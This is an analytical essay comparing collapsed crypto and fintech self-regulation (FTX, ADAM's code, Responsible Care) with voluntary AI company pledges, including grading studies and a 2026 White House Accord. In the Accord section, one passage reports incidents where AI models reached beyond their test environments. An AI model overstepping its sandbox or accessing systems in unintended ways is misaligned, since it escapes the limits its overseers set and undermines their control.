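# What failed self-regulation in crypto suggests about voluntary AI lab commitments

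## Self-regulation and the crypto and fintech collapses

Under self-regulation, the firms in an industry write their own rules and decide how closely to check on one another. Stockbrokers, chemical makers, nuclear plant operators, crypto exchanges and payment companies have all tried it. The companies that build the most capable AI models are now doing something similar. They publish safety policies, bring in outside testers and make joint promises to governments, most recently in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six of them signed in September 2026.

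Few of these measures are new. Crypto and fintech firms also had codes of conduct, reserve reports, auditors and industry bodies, yet several collapsed while holding billions of dollars of other people's money. This section examines what the measures achieved in those industries and where they failed.

### Why firms regulate themselves, and why they cheat

Firms usually defend self-regulation by pointing first to expertise and speed. Both are central to *Model for Effective Regulation* (2000), a report from IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators. Self-regulatory bodies wrote it with the stated purpose of advocating self-regulation. It argues that people who work in a market know where the abuses are and can change a rulebook faster than a legislature can change a statute. The rulebook is also a contract between the body and its members, so it can apply across borders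 where national law does not. The industry also pays for its own regulation. By one official estimate, the US futures industry's own regulator saved the government agency above it $3.5 million directly and another $16.2 million in avoided costs over three years in the 1980s.

A self-regulatory organization, or SRO, is a body that an industry runs or funds. It sets rules for its members and may police them, with or without legal powers. Many SROs have far less power than the best-known American example, FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to *Double Deference in Administrative Law*, FINRA wrote and enforced the rules for nearly 4,000 firms and about 640,000 brokers in the mid-2010s, and it levied $95.1 million in fines in 2015.

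Firms in the same industry also share a reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) collects evidence of this. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by an average of about 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the founding chairman of the industry's new safety body described each plant operator as a hostage of every other. A careful firm has good reason to want rules that also cover careless firms if outsiders cannot tell them apart.

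The remaining motive is to avoid government regulation. A few bad performers can lead legislators to regulate a whole industry, and a credible private scheme gives them a reason to wait.

A firm can have any of these four motives and still cheat. It benefits from the industry's shared reputation whether or not it follows the rules, and following them costs money. Suppose that ignoring a rule saves a firm $10 million, and that the firm would pay $50 million if the industry body caught it. The firm then comes out ahead on average if the chance of being caught is below one in five. The industry body influences both that chance and the penalty, and its funding comes from the firms it might catch.

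The effects of self-regulation have been measured unusually well in the chemical industry. In 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the main US trade association for chemical makers launched Responsible Care, a code of conduct that every member had to adopt. The code contained more than 100 management practices, but firms chose their own targets and graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check the grades. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical firms between 1990 and 1996, weighting each firm's emissions by toxicity. Firms that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to be members, and members cleaned up no faster than non-members.

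In some estimates, members improved more slowly than non-members, but that result was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. It is safer to conclude that the code brought no measurable benefit than that it did harm. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in these years, so non-members were improving too. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a smoke screen that made good and bad firms look alike and gave a firm something to point to after an accident.

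Barnett and King found that the damage one chemical firm's accident did to other firms in the industry rose after Bhopal and fell after Responsible Care began. So the program seems to have protected the industry's reputation without making its members cut pollution any faster than nonmembers did. This makes it harder to treat public confidence as evidence that a voluntary scheme is working.

Would a stronger industry body have done better? DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, model a self-regulatory organization (SRO) that cares only about its members' welfare and decides how often to investigate them for fraud and what penalties to impose. It investigates less often than customers would choose. If the government threatens to enforce the rules itself, the SRO does more, but only just enough to keep the government out. The laboratory experiment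 in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight: An Experimental Investigation* supported these predictions. But Van Koten (2015), in *Self-regulatory organizations under the shadow of governmental oversight*, shows that the reassuring part of the result depends on how one models the dealings between the SRO and the government.

The threat in this model is a statutory backstop, a law or public regulator that can act when self-regulation fails. Nuclear power had such a backstop in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The industry's safety institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. The chemical makers' association had no comparable arrangement for Responsible Care. King and Lenox think this may explain why the nuclear scheme has the better reputation, but the nuclear industry also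 had fewer firms and less competition, so the comparison cannot establish that the backstop was the reason.

The standard objection to self-regulatory organizations (SROs) is regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or their enforcement to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. SRO members have an obvious interest in gentle rules and in rules that keep newcomers out. In the IOSCO report, SROs reply that government regulators, which serve as the backstop, also face industry pressure and are not necessarily more immune to it. This is a fair point, and the crypto exchange FTX applied such pressure when it lobbied in Washington over the rules for its own market. But the point supports watching both kinds of regulator rather than trusting SROs.

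### What an accountant's report can mean

Accountants do much of the private checking in finance, and three of their services are easy to confuse. A hypothetical exchange owes its customers $100 million but has only $70 million left. It borrows $30 million on December 30 and calls in an accountant the next day.

Under *agreed-upon procedures*, the exchange chooses the steps the accountant performs. It asks the accountant to look up the balances of five crypto wallets at midnight, and the report gives the total, $100 million. The accountant offers no opinion on whether those were the right steps. In an *attestation*, the accountant reports on one specific claim, say that the exchange controlled $100 million at midnight, which is true. In an *audit*, the accountant gives an opinion on the full financial statements, including debts. A competent auditor should find that the exchange now owes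 its customers and lender a combined $130 million and has $100 million to pay them.

Staff at the PCAOB, the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies, described the same use of borrowed money in *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023). They warned that readers of a crypto firm's reserve report would not know if the assets were on loan, and that the report would offer no assurance about what happened to the assets the day after. Some crypto firms nonetheless presented these reports as equal to an audit, or more "precise" than one. The SEC's *Investors in the Crypto Asset Markets Should Exercise Caution* calls that a red flag. The agency's chief accountant went further in *The Potential Pitfalls of Purported Crypto “Assurance” Work*, and advised accountants whose clients mislead the public in this way to consider a "noisy withdrawal", which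 means quitting and saying so.

In AI, the word "audit" has a looser meaning, an outside assessment of a company's safety practices against stated criteria. Here too, it matters who chose the steps and what they left out.

### Six collapses

The table lists the cases most relevant to the comparison with AI. The Celsius figure comes from *Crypto's Crisis of Trust* (Goldsmith Romero, 2023), a speech by a commissioner of the US derivatives regulator, and the FTX figure comes from Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026). The other amounts are commonly reported figures, which I have rounded.

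| Firm | Size of the loss | What went wrong | Private check in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Gox, crypto exchange (2014) | About 850,000 bitcoin, then worth close to $500 million; some 200,000 turned up later | Thieves drained its wallets over several years | A large bitcoin transfer in 2011, meant to show that it held the coins |
| Coincheck, crypto exchange (2018) | About $530 million in the cryptocurrency NEM | Hackers emptied a wallet that the exchange kept online | Membership of a trade association with voluntary standards |
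| Wirecard, payment company (2020) | €1.9 billion | The cash in its accounts did not exist | Yearly audits by EY; a private panel that reviewed company accounts |
| Terra, issuer of a "stable" coin (2022) | About $40 billion in market value | The coin's dollar price rested on a sister token, and a run sank both | A bitcoin reserve held by an affiliated foundation |
| Celsius, crypto lender (2022) | $4.2 billion in deposits to which customers lost title | It could not meet withdrawals | Weekly video assurances from its chief executive |
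| FTX, crypto exchange (2022) | $8 billion | It let an affiliated trading firm use customers' money | Audited accounts for some group companies, none for the trading firm |

These amounts measure different things, so adding them up would be misleading. Mt. Gox and Coincheck lost coins to thieves. Wirecard's €1.9 billion never existed. Terra's $40 billion is the fall in the market value of two tokens, much of which buyers had never paid in cash.

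Sam Bankman-Fried opened FTX in 2019, when he already owned a trading firm called Alameda Research. Customers sent FTX dollars and crypto to trade. FTX mixed these assets with its own and let Alameda draw on them, while software concealed the misuse. Alameda spent the money on investments and other payments. Bankman-Fried also took loans from the group, and Goldsmith Romero cites testimony that in one case he signed as both lender and borrower. According to the appeals court ruling reported in Investment Executive's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction*, customer money also went into real estate and political donations, and he falsified business records to hide the transactions. Throughout, he told customers that their funds were safe. In November 2022 too many of them asked for their money at once, and FTX filed for bankruptcy. He is serving 25 years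 in prison, and the appeals court upheld his fraud conviction in June 2026.

Estimates of the fraud vary with who counts as a victim. Ilyina-Orak's *Preventing Another FTX* puts it at $11 billion, counting investors and lenders as well as customers. Bankman-Fried has maintained that FTX was always solvent. Some of its investments did pay off after the bankruptcy, notably a stake in the AI company Anthropic, and Molly White notes in her newsletter on the crypto industry that the proceeds helped substantially to repay customers. The court was not persuaded by his argument. Under US law, using a material lie to get someone's money is fraud even if a later investment happens to pay off.

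### Three ways to fail

To say that self-regulation "failed" in these cases is to run together three different problems, and they call for different repairs.

In some cases there was no rule to break, and Celsius is the clearest example. No binding industry standard required a crypto lender to keep customers' money separate from its own. A bankruptcy judge held that the terms Celsius's customers had clicked through made their deposits the company's property, which left about 600,000 account holders in line with the other unsecured creditors. Celsius was not an outlier. In January 2023, after FTX had collapsed, Goldsmith Romero warned that the user agreements of Coinbase and Kraken, two of the largest exchanges, still appeared to let them mix customers' assets with their own. A written promise to keep those assets separate would have helped customers by giving them a claim.

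In other cases, including FTX and Wirecard, a rule or promise existed but nobody properly verified it. Another pledge would have changed nothing at either company. FTX said customers' funds were safe and advertised itself as the most trusted way to buy and sell crypto. Sophisticated investors, including venture capital firms and a Canadian teachers' pension fund, had reason to check these claims. They put nearly $2 billion into the company over about six months, at valuations that rose to $32 billion. Yet the man who took over in bankruptcy found no independent board and hardly any records. Wirecard paid an auditor, who signed its accounts year after year without properly verifying them.

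Sometimes people know about a breach and nobody punishes it. The chemical makers' association had a policy of expelling any member that persistently ignored Responsible Care. But when King and Lenox wrote, about a decade into the program, it had expelled no one for failing to meet the requirements, and a member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". More inspection would not have helped much, since the association already had reports of slow progress and responded by offering help.

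In April 2021, a year and a half before FTX collapsed, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that traders were complaining in private that Bankman-Fried ran both the exchange and a firm that traded heavily on it, in an article that Ilyina-Orak quotes. US stock markets would not have allowed this dual role. Strictly speaking, there was no rule for him to breach, although the case resembles a known breach that went unpunished. The traders had noticed the right problem, but no body had both a rule against it and the power to make him choose between the two businesses.

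## Industry codes in crypto and fintech

FTX belonged to the Association for Digital Asset Markets (ADAM), whose code was one of several that crypto firms wrote for themselves between 2014 and 2022. The code allowed exchanges to have a trading arm. It also encouraged members to disclose conflicts of interest and to keep information about clients' orders away from any affiliated trading desk, as ADAM (2021) explained in a letter to the SEC.

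### From Mt. Gox to FTX

The first industry code appeared in February 2014, as Mt. Gox shut down. Executives of six bitcoin companies, including Coinbase, Kraken, Bitstamp and Circle, signed a statement preserved as Circle's *Joint Statement Regarding MtGox*. They blamed "one company's abhorrent actions" and said any firm holding customers' bitcoin should have certain safeguards, including regular independent security audits, adequate reserves and "clear policies to not use customer assets for proprietary trading". FTX later used customer assets for such trading, and its customers lost their money as a result.

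The signatories named nobody to check on them, and no organization existed that could expel them. CoinDesk (2014) also reported comments from readers who said that the companies had deleted the word "insolvent" from the statement after posting it.

None of the six companies later collapsed with its customers' money, which counts in their favor, but it is harder to say whether they kept to the list. In a 2023 lawsuit, the SEC alleged that Coinbase did not separate customers' crypto from its own. The agency dropped the case in 2025 without a trial, and mixing assets is different from spending them. But a customer who read the statement in 2014 could not find out how Coinbase stored its coins.

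In March 2018 Gemini, the exchange founded by Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, proposed an industry body much closer to a regulator. *A Proposal for a Self-Regulatory Organization for the U.S. Virtual Currency Industry* (2018) described a Virtual Commodity Association whose members would certify every year that they followed its "Sound Practices". The association would also examine members periodically, report on whether they complied, and impose "agreed upon sanctions" if they did not. Of the crypto schemes described here, only this one planned for firms to be inspected by anyone but themselves.

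The Virtual Commodity Association seems never to have become an official self-regulatory organization (SRO). Exiger (2019), a compliance company advising the association, reported in July that the group had four members (Gemini, Bittrex, Bitstamp and bitFlyer) and six committees, including one for enforcement. It was still working toward official SRO status. Nearly two years later, the Association for Digital Asset Markets (ADAM) told the SEC that the digital asset business had no registered SRO.

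Part of the difficulty was legal. Gemini took as its model the National Futures Association, which works alongside the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC. But in ordinary bitcoin trading, the CFTC could only pursue fraud and manipulation, so it had no general authority to share with a private body. Japan removed this obstacle by law, and its exchange association received official powers.

Global Digital Finance (GDF), a London-based association, took a lighter approach. It published the first parts of its code in October 2018, after a consultation that drew 640 comments, and the code later grew to ten parts. According to GDF's guide, *The GDF Code of Conduct*, a firm joins the association, fills in a form certifying that it complies, and is listed on a public register, which GDF also sends to a group of regulators every quarter. The guide describes no inspections or penalties. GDF's *Committing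 to the GDF Code of Conduct* (2019) says that certified firms could use the GDF logo in their marketing and that annual dues for the smallest companies were $1,000. One member of GDF's advisory council said certification "gives us a competitive edge."

After FTX failed, the association, by then called GBBC Digital Finance, said it was disappointed and "unwavering in our commitment" to its codes. It did not say whether FTX had ever certified. In December 2022 it issued more standards, which its *Global Cryptoasset Standards* (2022) describes as built on the FX Global Code, a voluntary code for currency traders. It was still active in July 2024, when it announced a partnership with GLEIF (2024), the foundation that manages a global system of company identifiers.

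Finance Magnates' *Crypto Industry Leaders Post Global Code of Conduct Rules* pointed out that currency firms had come under pressure from their trading partners to adopt the currency code, while adoption of the crypto version depended on industry leaders taking up the message. A code without inspectors can still have force if important customers refuse to deal with firms that have not signed it.

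ADAM, the association FTX joined, began in October 2018 with ten members. It said at the outset that it would "monitor compliance", according to CoinDesk's *Galaxy Digital, Cumberland and More Plan New Crypto Code of Conduct*. Its 12-page code came out a year later. The general counsel of Paxos, a founding member, told CoinDesk that "we can't be too prescriptive" because the members ran such different businesses (*With Code of Conduct, Trade Group ADAM Seeks Legitimacy for Crypto*, 2019).

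Every ADAM member had to sign the code of conduct. The Block's *Crypto trading alliance ADAM issues code of conduct* reported that a member accused of a violation would face a board-level review and might lose its membership. An expelled firm would have lost the association's endorsement, but not a license or the right to trade.

By 2022 FTX also had representatives on the board that would have conducted such a review. The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried's favorite lobby group is on life support* (2023) reported that the general counsel and head of policy of FTX's US business both sat on it until FTX collapsed. ADAM's chief executive had also taken $200,000 a year in consulting fees from another FTX company. After the collapse, ADAM quietly removed all mention of FTX and its employees. By early 2023 it had lost its chief executive and remaining full-time staff, and a lobbying firm that had worked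 for FTX was running it day to day.

Coinbase and seven other firms launched the Crypto Rating Council in September 2019 to assess how likely tokens were to be securities. This was often unclear, and US law imposes extra duties on anyone who trades securities. The council scored each token from 1 (few signs of being a security) to 5 (many). CoinDesk (2019) reported that the council had rated 20 tokens at launch, with bitcoin at 1 and XRP at 4 or above.

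The firms promised very little based on these scores. The Next Web's *Exchanges form Crypto Rating Council, but pre-emptively admit its ratings mean nothing* (2019) quotes the council's disclaimer that a score "does not reflect the opinion of any member". A high score also did not oblige a member to stop trading the token. Coinbase kept offering XRP until the SEC sued the company behind it in December 2020. A judge later ruled that some sales of XRP were securities transactions and others were not, so a score below 5 was defensible. A version of the council's website marked 2023 still listed 14 members, but two of the founders, Kraken and Bittrex, were no longer among them.

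Bankman-Fried wrote the last set of standards alone and published it as a draft, *Possible Digital Asset Industry Standards*, on October 19, 2022. He proposed shared lists of sanctioned addresses, limits on what hackers could keep as a reward for returning stolen funds, knowledge tests for customers, and proof that the issuers of dollar-backed coins held the dollars. Most of the argument that followed was about his suggestion that some websites offering decentralized finance might need licenses. No other company had signed the draft, and it created no enforcement body. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11.

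### Which of the failed firms had signed

ADAM's letters to regulators settle the question for its own code, because they list the members. FTX.com and FTX.us both appear in April 2021, nineteen months before the collapse. They appear again in March 2022, when the Association for Digital Asset Markets (2022) urged the CFTC to approve an application by FTX and stated that every member agreed to follow the code. BlockFi, a crypto lender that went bankrupt in November 2022, is on both lists. So is Genesis, whose lending companies went bankrupt in January 2023. (The founding member of ADAM was Genesis's trading company, which did not file.)

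The code's custody provision required members to keep an audit trail of client property and to ensure that it was "appropriately segregated" from their own. FTX broke this rule on a scale of billions of dollars while its employees sat on the association's board. Alameda, the trading firm that spent the money, is on neither list. Celsius and the company behind Terra are also absent from both, so they had made no promise under this code.

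In 2019 the chief executive of BlockFi, a crypto lender, told Bitcoin Magazine that membership of the Association for Digital Asset Markets (ADAM) could become "a stamp of approval of sorts", a sign to customers that a company would "treat them well and safeguard their funds" (*Do Bitcoin Companies Need a Code of Conduct?*). In February 2022 the SEC charged BlockFi with failing to register its lending product (Goodwin, *2022 Year in Review*, 2023). The SEC's order also found that BlockFi had misled the public for more than two years about how risky its loans were. BlockFi settled without admitting or denying the findings.

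ADAM's code asked members to be truthful in their statements. Yet in its March 2022 letter, written a month after the order, ADAM still named BlockFi as a member and assured the CFTC that "our members seek full compliance". Nobody needed to inspect BlockFi, because a federal agency had already done so and published the result.

Signatories of the other schemes also ran into trouble. Genesis helped found the Crypto Rating Council, which still listed it in the version of its website marked 2023. Gemini had passed its customers' crypto to Genesis through a program called Earn, and about $900 million was stuck there when Genesis stopped withdrawals. The customers got their crypto back in 2024. By then the episode had damaged the Winklevoss twins, who had proposed the industry's most serious self-regulator. Roberts (2023), in *Crypto's corporate crisis is over*, wrote that they had "ruined their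 reputations".

### Peer-to-peer lending in Britain

Peer-to-peer lending platforms match savers with borrowers, and in 2011 Britain had no rules specific to them. Zopa, Funding Circle and RateSetter, the three largest, founded the Peer-to-Peer Finance Association that year. Members had to keep lenders' money separate from their own, have a plan for collecting outstanding loans if the platform closed, and publish figures on bad debts. The association also asked the government to regulate the industry, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began doing so in April 2014.

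This changed the consequences of leaving. RateSetter quit the association in 2017, after disclosing that it had used its own money to shield its lenders from a troubled loan. It could no longer claim membership, but the FCA still supervised it. If a crypto firm had left ADAM, no particular supervisor would have overseen how it kept its customers' coins, at least in the ordinary US market for bitcoin.

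The British code deserves only limited credit, because statutory regulation arrived within three years, before the code had faced a serious test on its own. Regulation did not prevent failures either. Lendy, a platform the FCA had authorized, collapsed in 2019 with roughly £160 million in loans outstanding.

### Could an outsider have told?

A promise is easier to rely on if outsiders can see when the firm breaks it. The table sorts some of the promises on that basis.

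| Promise | Code | Could an outsider detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| To publish figures on bad debts | Peer-to-Peer Finance Association | Yes, if the figures are missing; not if they are wrong |
| To give "reasonable notice" before changing custody terms | ADAM | Yes, customers would see the dates |
| To have security "independently audited and tested on a regular basis" | Mt. Gox statement | Only if the firm publishes the audits, which the statement did not demand |
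| To certify compliance with "Sound Practices" every year | Virtual Commodity Association | A missing certificate, yes; a false one, only through an examination |
| To keep client assets "appropriately segregated" | ADAM | No, this takes access to the firm's records |
| Not to use customer assets for proprietary trading | Mt. Gox statement | No, this takes access to the firm's records |
| To take "reasonable steps" to avoid trading regulated products without a license | GDF | Hardly, since people can disagree about what is reasonable |

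The wording of the last promise comes from Global Digital Finance's *Principles for Token Trading Platforms* (2021). It is vague, but the main problem with these codes was that nobody outside the companies could check the promises about customers' money. Those promises were fairly clear, and they were the ones that would have protected FTX's customers if kept. An AI company that pledges to test a model before release puts the public in a similar position, unless it also agrees to let someone outside the company see the tests.

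Some of ADAM's language also left room for evasion. In its 2021 letter, ADAM wrote that its code *required* safeguards for custody, but that members were *encouraged* to disclose conflicts of interest and to build barriers around client information. A member could do neither of the latter without violating the code. If the traders who worried about Alameda had complained to ADAM, Bankman-Fried could have answered that FTX had considered the advice and was not required to follow it.

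### Who joins

*Adverse selection* occurs when a scheme attracts the participants its organizers least want. Insurance is the standard example, because people who expect to make a claim are the most eager to buy it. An industry code can have the same problem. A firm with a good reputation gains little from a code's badge, while a firm with something to hide may gain a lot, and if nobody checks the firms, both can get the badge on the same terms.

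Responsible Care fits this description, because King and Lenox found that it drew the heavier polluters. But that finding concerns only one program, and chemical companies might have had other reasons to join their trade association.

Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, widened the comparison to programs run by four US trade associations and looked at whether the heavier polluters in each industry were more likely to join. They concluded that programs without a credible threat of expulsion tended to attract worse performers, and that a program could avoid this if its association was prepared to expel firms. Four programs are too few to rule out other differences between the industries. The result is plausible, though, because a firm that expects to break the rules has less reason to join if it also expects to be publicly expelled.

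The March 2022 letter lists 31 members, and at least four of them (FTX.com, FTX.us, BlockFi and Genesis) belonged to groups that were in bankruptcy within about ten months. That is a poor record for an association that advertised high standards, and it means customers could not treat membership as a sign of safety. It does not establish adverse selection, in which codes attract the worst firms, because that would also require the failure rate among comparable firms that stayed out. Celsius, which was not a member, failed too.

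### Codes as drafts of later law

The best argument for these codes may be that they let firms try out a rule before a government writes it into law, which gives legislators something to work from. There is some evidence that regulators used them. GDF quotes a member of its regulators' forum who had consulted the code when developing guidance on crypto. ADAM sent the SEC its custody rules in response to the agency's questions. The British lending code already covered many of the subjects in the FCA's 2014 rules, including separate client money and plans for winding down a platform.

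The 2014 statement resembles the European Union's later crypto regulation, MiCA, which requires firms to keep customers' crypto separate and forbids them to use it for their own account. But the resemblance is little evidence that the statement influenced MiCA, because US stockbrokers had been under a similar duty for decades, and ADAM's letter discusses the very rule that imposes it. On the central question of how firms handle customers' assets, the codes mostly copied existing law. What they added was mainly technical, such as what a custodian should tell clients when a blockchain splits in two, or who owns the free tokens that issuers sometimes hand out to holders.

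After FTX failed, *We can't afford to wait for government to lead crypto regulation*, an opinion piece in American Banker, called on crypto firms to write their own framework, including a rule that exchanges prove their reserves. It predicted that this would produce rules faster than waiting for governments. That is probably true, but a lack of rules was not what hurt FTX's customers. The industry had already put the rule that mattered in a statement in 2014, within days of the Mt. Gox collapse, and FTX had signed a version of it. Making it binding took longer. British peer-to-peer lenders had a code for less than three years before a regulator had the power to enforce one. MiCA's rules for crypto exchanges took effect at the end of 2024, almost eleven years after the Mt. Gox statement and two years after FTX went bankrupt.

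## What AI companies have pledged and what they have kept

Seven AI companies made joint promises at the White House in July 2023 but, like the bitcoin companies in 2014, appointed nobody to check whether they kept them. The record on the AI promises is much fuller, though, because researchers have graded them line by line and several companies have publicly rewritten their own policies and explained why.

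### Promises from 2023 to 2026

The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple followed in July 2024, which made 16. All of them accepted the same eight commitments:

1. To try to make their models misbehave before release, a practice called red-teaming, and to have outsiders try too.
2. To share information about risks with one another and with governments.
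3. To protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.
4. To reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. To label AI-generated sound and images.
6. To report publicly on what their models can and cannot do.
7. To do research on risks to society.
8. To put AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the July text covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. A company slightly behind the leader could have read it as covering none of its products. In September the White House changed the scope to any model more powerful than the same company's previous best. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

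In May 2024, 16 companies made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had also signed in Washington, and the newcomers included xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and China's Zhipu. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. Each company would state what level of risk it considered intolerable. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level.

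That is the most demanding promise in any of these documents, even though each company could set its own limit. It was not entirely new, since Anthropic had published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed before the Seoul summit. The policies consist of if-then rules. Anthropic's, for example, came to require stronger security and tighter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make biological weapons.

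Two more voluntary arrangements followed in 2026. On June 2 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of the most capable models before their release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished 17 months* (2026). In August the leading companies met officials at the White House and left with a new voluntary framework. The government has kept that framework private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), whereas the crypto codes were public, so customers could at least read what a firm had promised.

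### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Musk's company as xAI, while the White House called it SpaceX in December. xAI is now part of SpaceX, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where the executives agreed the text, but neither company signed, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

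Each signatory agreed to put four layers of control in place:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
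3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The clause about hacking followed incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models reached beyond their test environments. The rest of the Accord asked for little new, and Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The Accord included no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

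The Accord also had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

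Outsiders will be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to judge its minimum standards, since the companies promised *internal* standards. The scope of the audits is still undecided, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they have no deadline. The auditors' reports will go to the board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish them.

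### Grading the 2023 commitments

The fullest test of any of these pledges is the study by Wang and colleagues. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase quoted from the text, and looked for evidence on all 16 companies up to December 31, 2024. A company earned one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the phrase described, and zero if the documents fell short or the search found none. News reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

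OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with 13%. The published version gives the average as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results, and the first preprint by Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 52%, but these differences don't affect the argument.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. (The results section of the published version gives 22.9% instead, which cannot be right. With three indicators for this commitment, the 16 companies could earn 48 points between them. Eleven earned none and nobody earned all three, so the total was at most ten points, or 21%. An average of 17% means eight points.)

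Some of those zeros are less alarming than they look. Palantir mostly builds on other companies' models, so it had few weights of its own to guard, and Meta let anyone download the weights of its best model. Wang and colleagues criticize the White House for giving the same list to companies in different businesses. But Cohere and Nvidia, which do train models, also scored zero.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that build the most capable models, took the top six places and averaged 74%. The other ten companies averaged 41%. This appears to be the opposite of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, which attracted the heavier polluters, but the comparison is loose because the Forum's members are also the large developers that the White House had in mind when it drafted the commitments. Forum membership also helped companies earn a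 point for sharing information about risks, but one point in 30 explains very little of the gap.

### Disclosure and conduct

A company can keep a promise without telling anyone. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reasons to keep security measures private, since a detailed account of how a company monitors its staff for spies would help a spy. On this view, the study measured how much companies disclosed but presented the result as a measure of how well they behaved.

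Wang and colleagues concede that a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, but argue that it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose because they made these promises publicly, to earn the public's trust, and had spoken in favor of transparency. The scores also rest only on the companies' own documents, so a company can raise its score by publishing more. At least one company earned each of the three points on weight security. Anthropic disclosed that it had a program against insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft described how they restrict access to weights. Other companies could presumably disclose as much without helping anyone steal their weights.

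This is a good reason to use the score as a measure of accountability, but a weaker reason to use it as a measure of conduct. In particular, the 17% for weight security does not measure the share of companies that protect their models.

The method can also err in a company's favor, because it relies on the company's own statements. By this standard, FTX would have earned a point for keeping customers' assets safe, because it often said publicly that they were. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other actions undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

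The grading was also somewhat imprecise. The two scorers agreed on 76% of their first judgments, which Wang and colleagues call substantial. But each judgment was a yes or no, so if both scorers said yes about half the time, they would have agreed on about half of the cases by chance. In that case, 76% is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Much of the trouble came from the wording of the commitments, which didn't make clear what a company would have to do to "advance privacy", for example.

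A larger gap is that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group. They scored only signatories, at one point in time, whereas King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with chemical firms outside it. We therefore can't tell from their results whether OpenAI did 25 of these things because it had promised to or would have done them anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on this in future.

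Broader scorecards grade companies on their safety practices in general rather than on whether they kept their promises. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published an expert panel's grades for eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a C+, and xAI and Meta each got a D. A company that had promised little could get a low grade without breaking any promise.

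### Missed dates and late reports

The Seoul promise is easier to check because it had a deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported shortly after the French summit that most of the 16 signatories had not fully kept it, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI. Full compliance is a strict test, and companies failed it in different ways. Meta had published a framework on time, a week before the summit, while Mistral had not published one. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, when 20 had signed.

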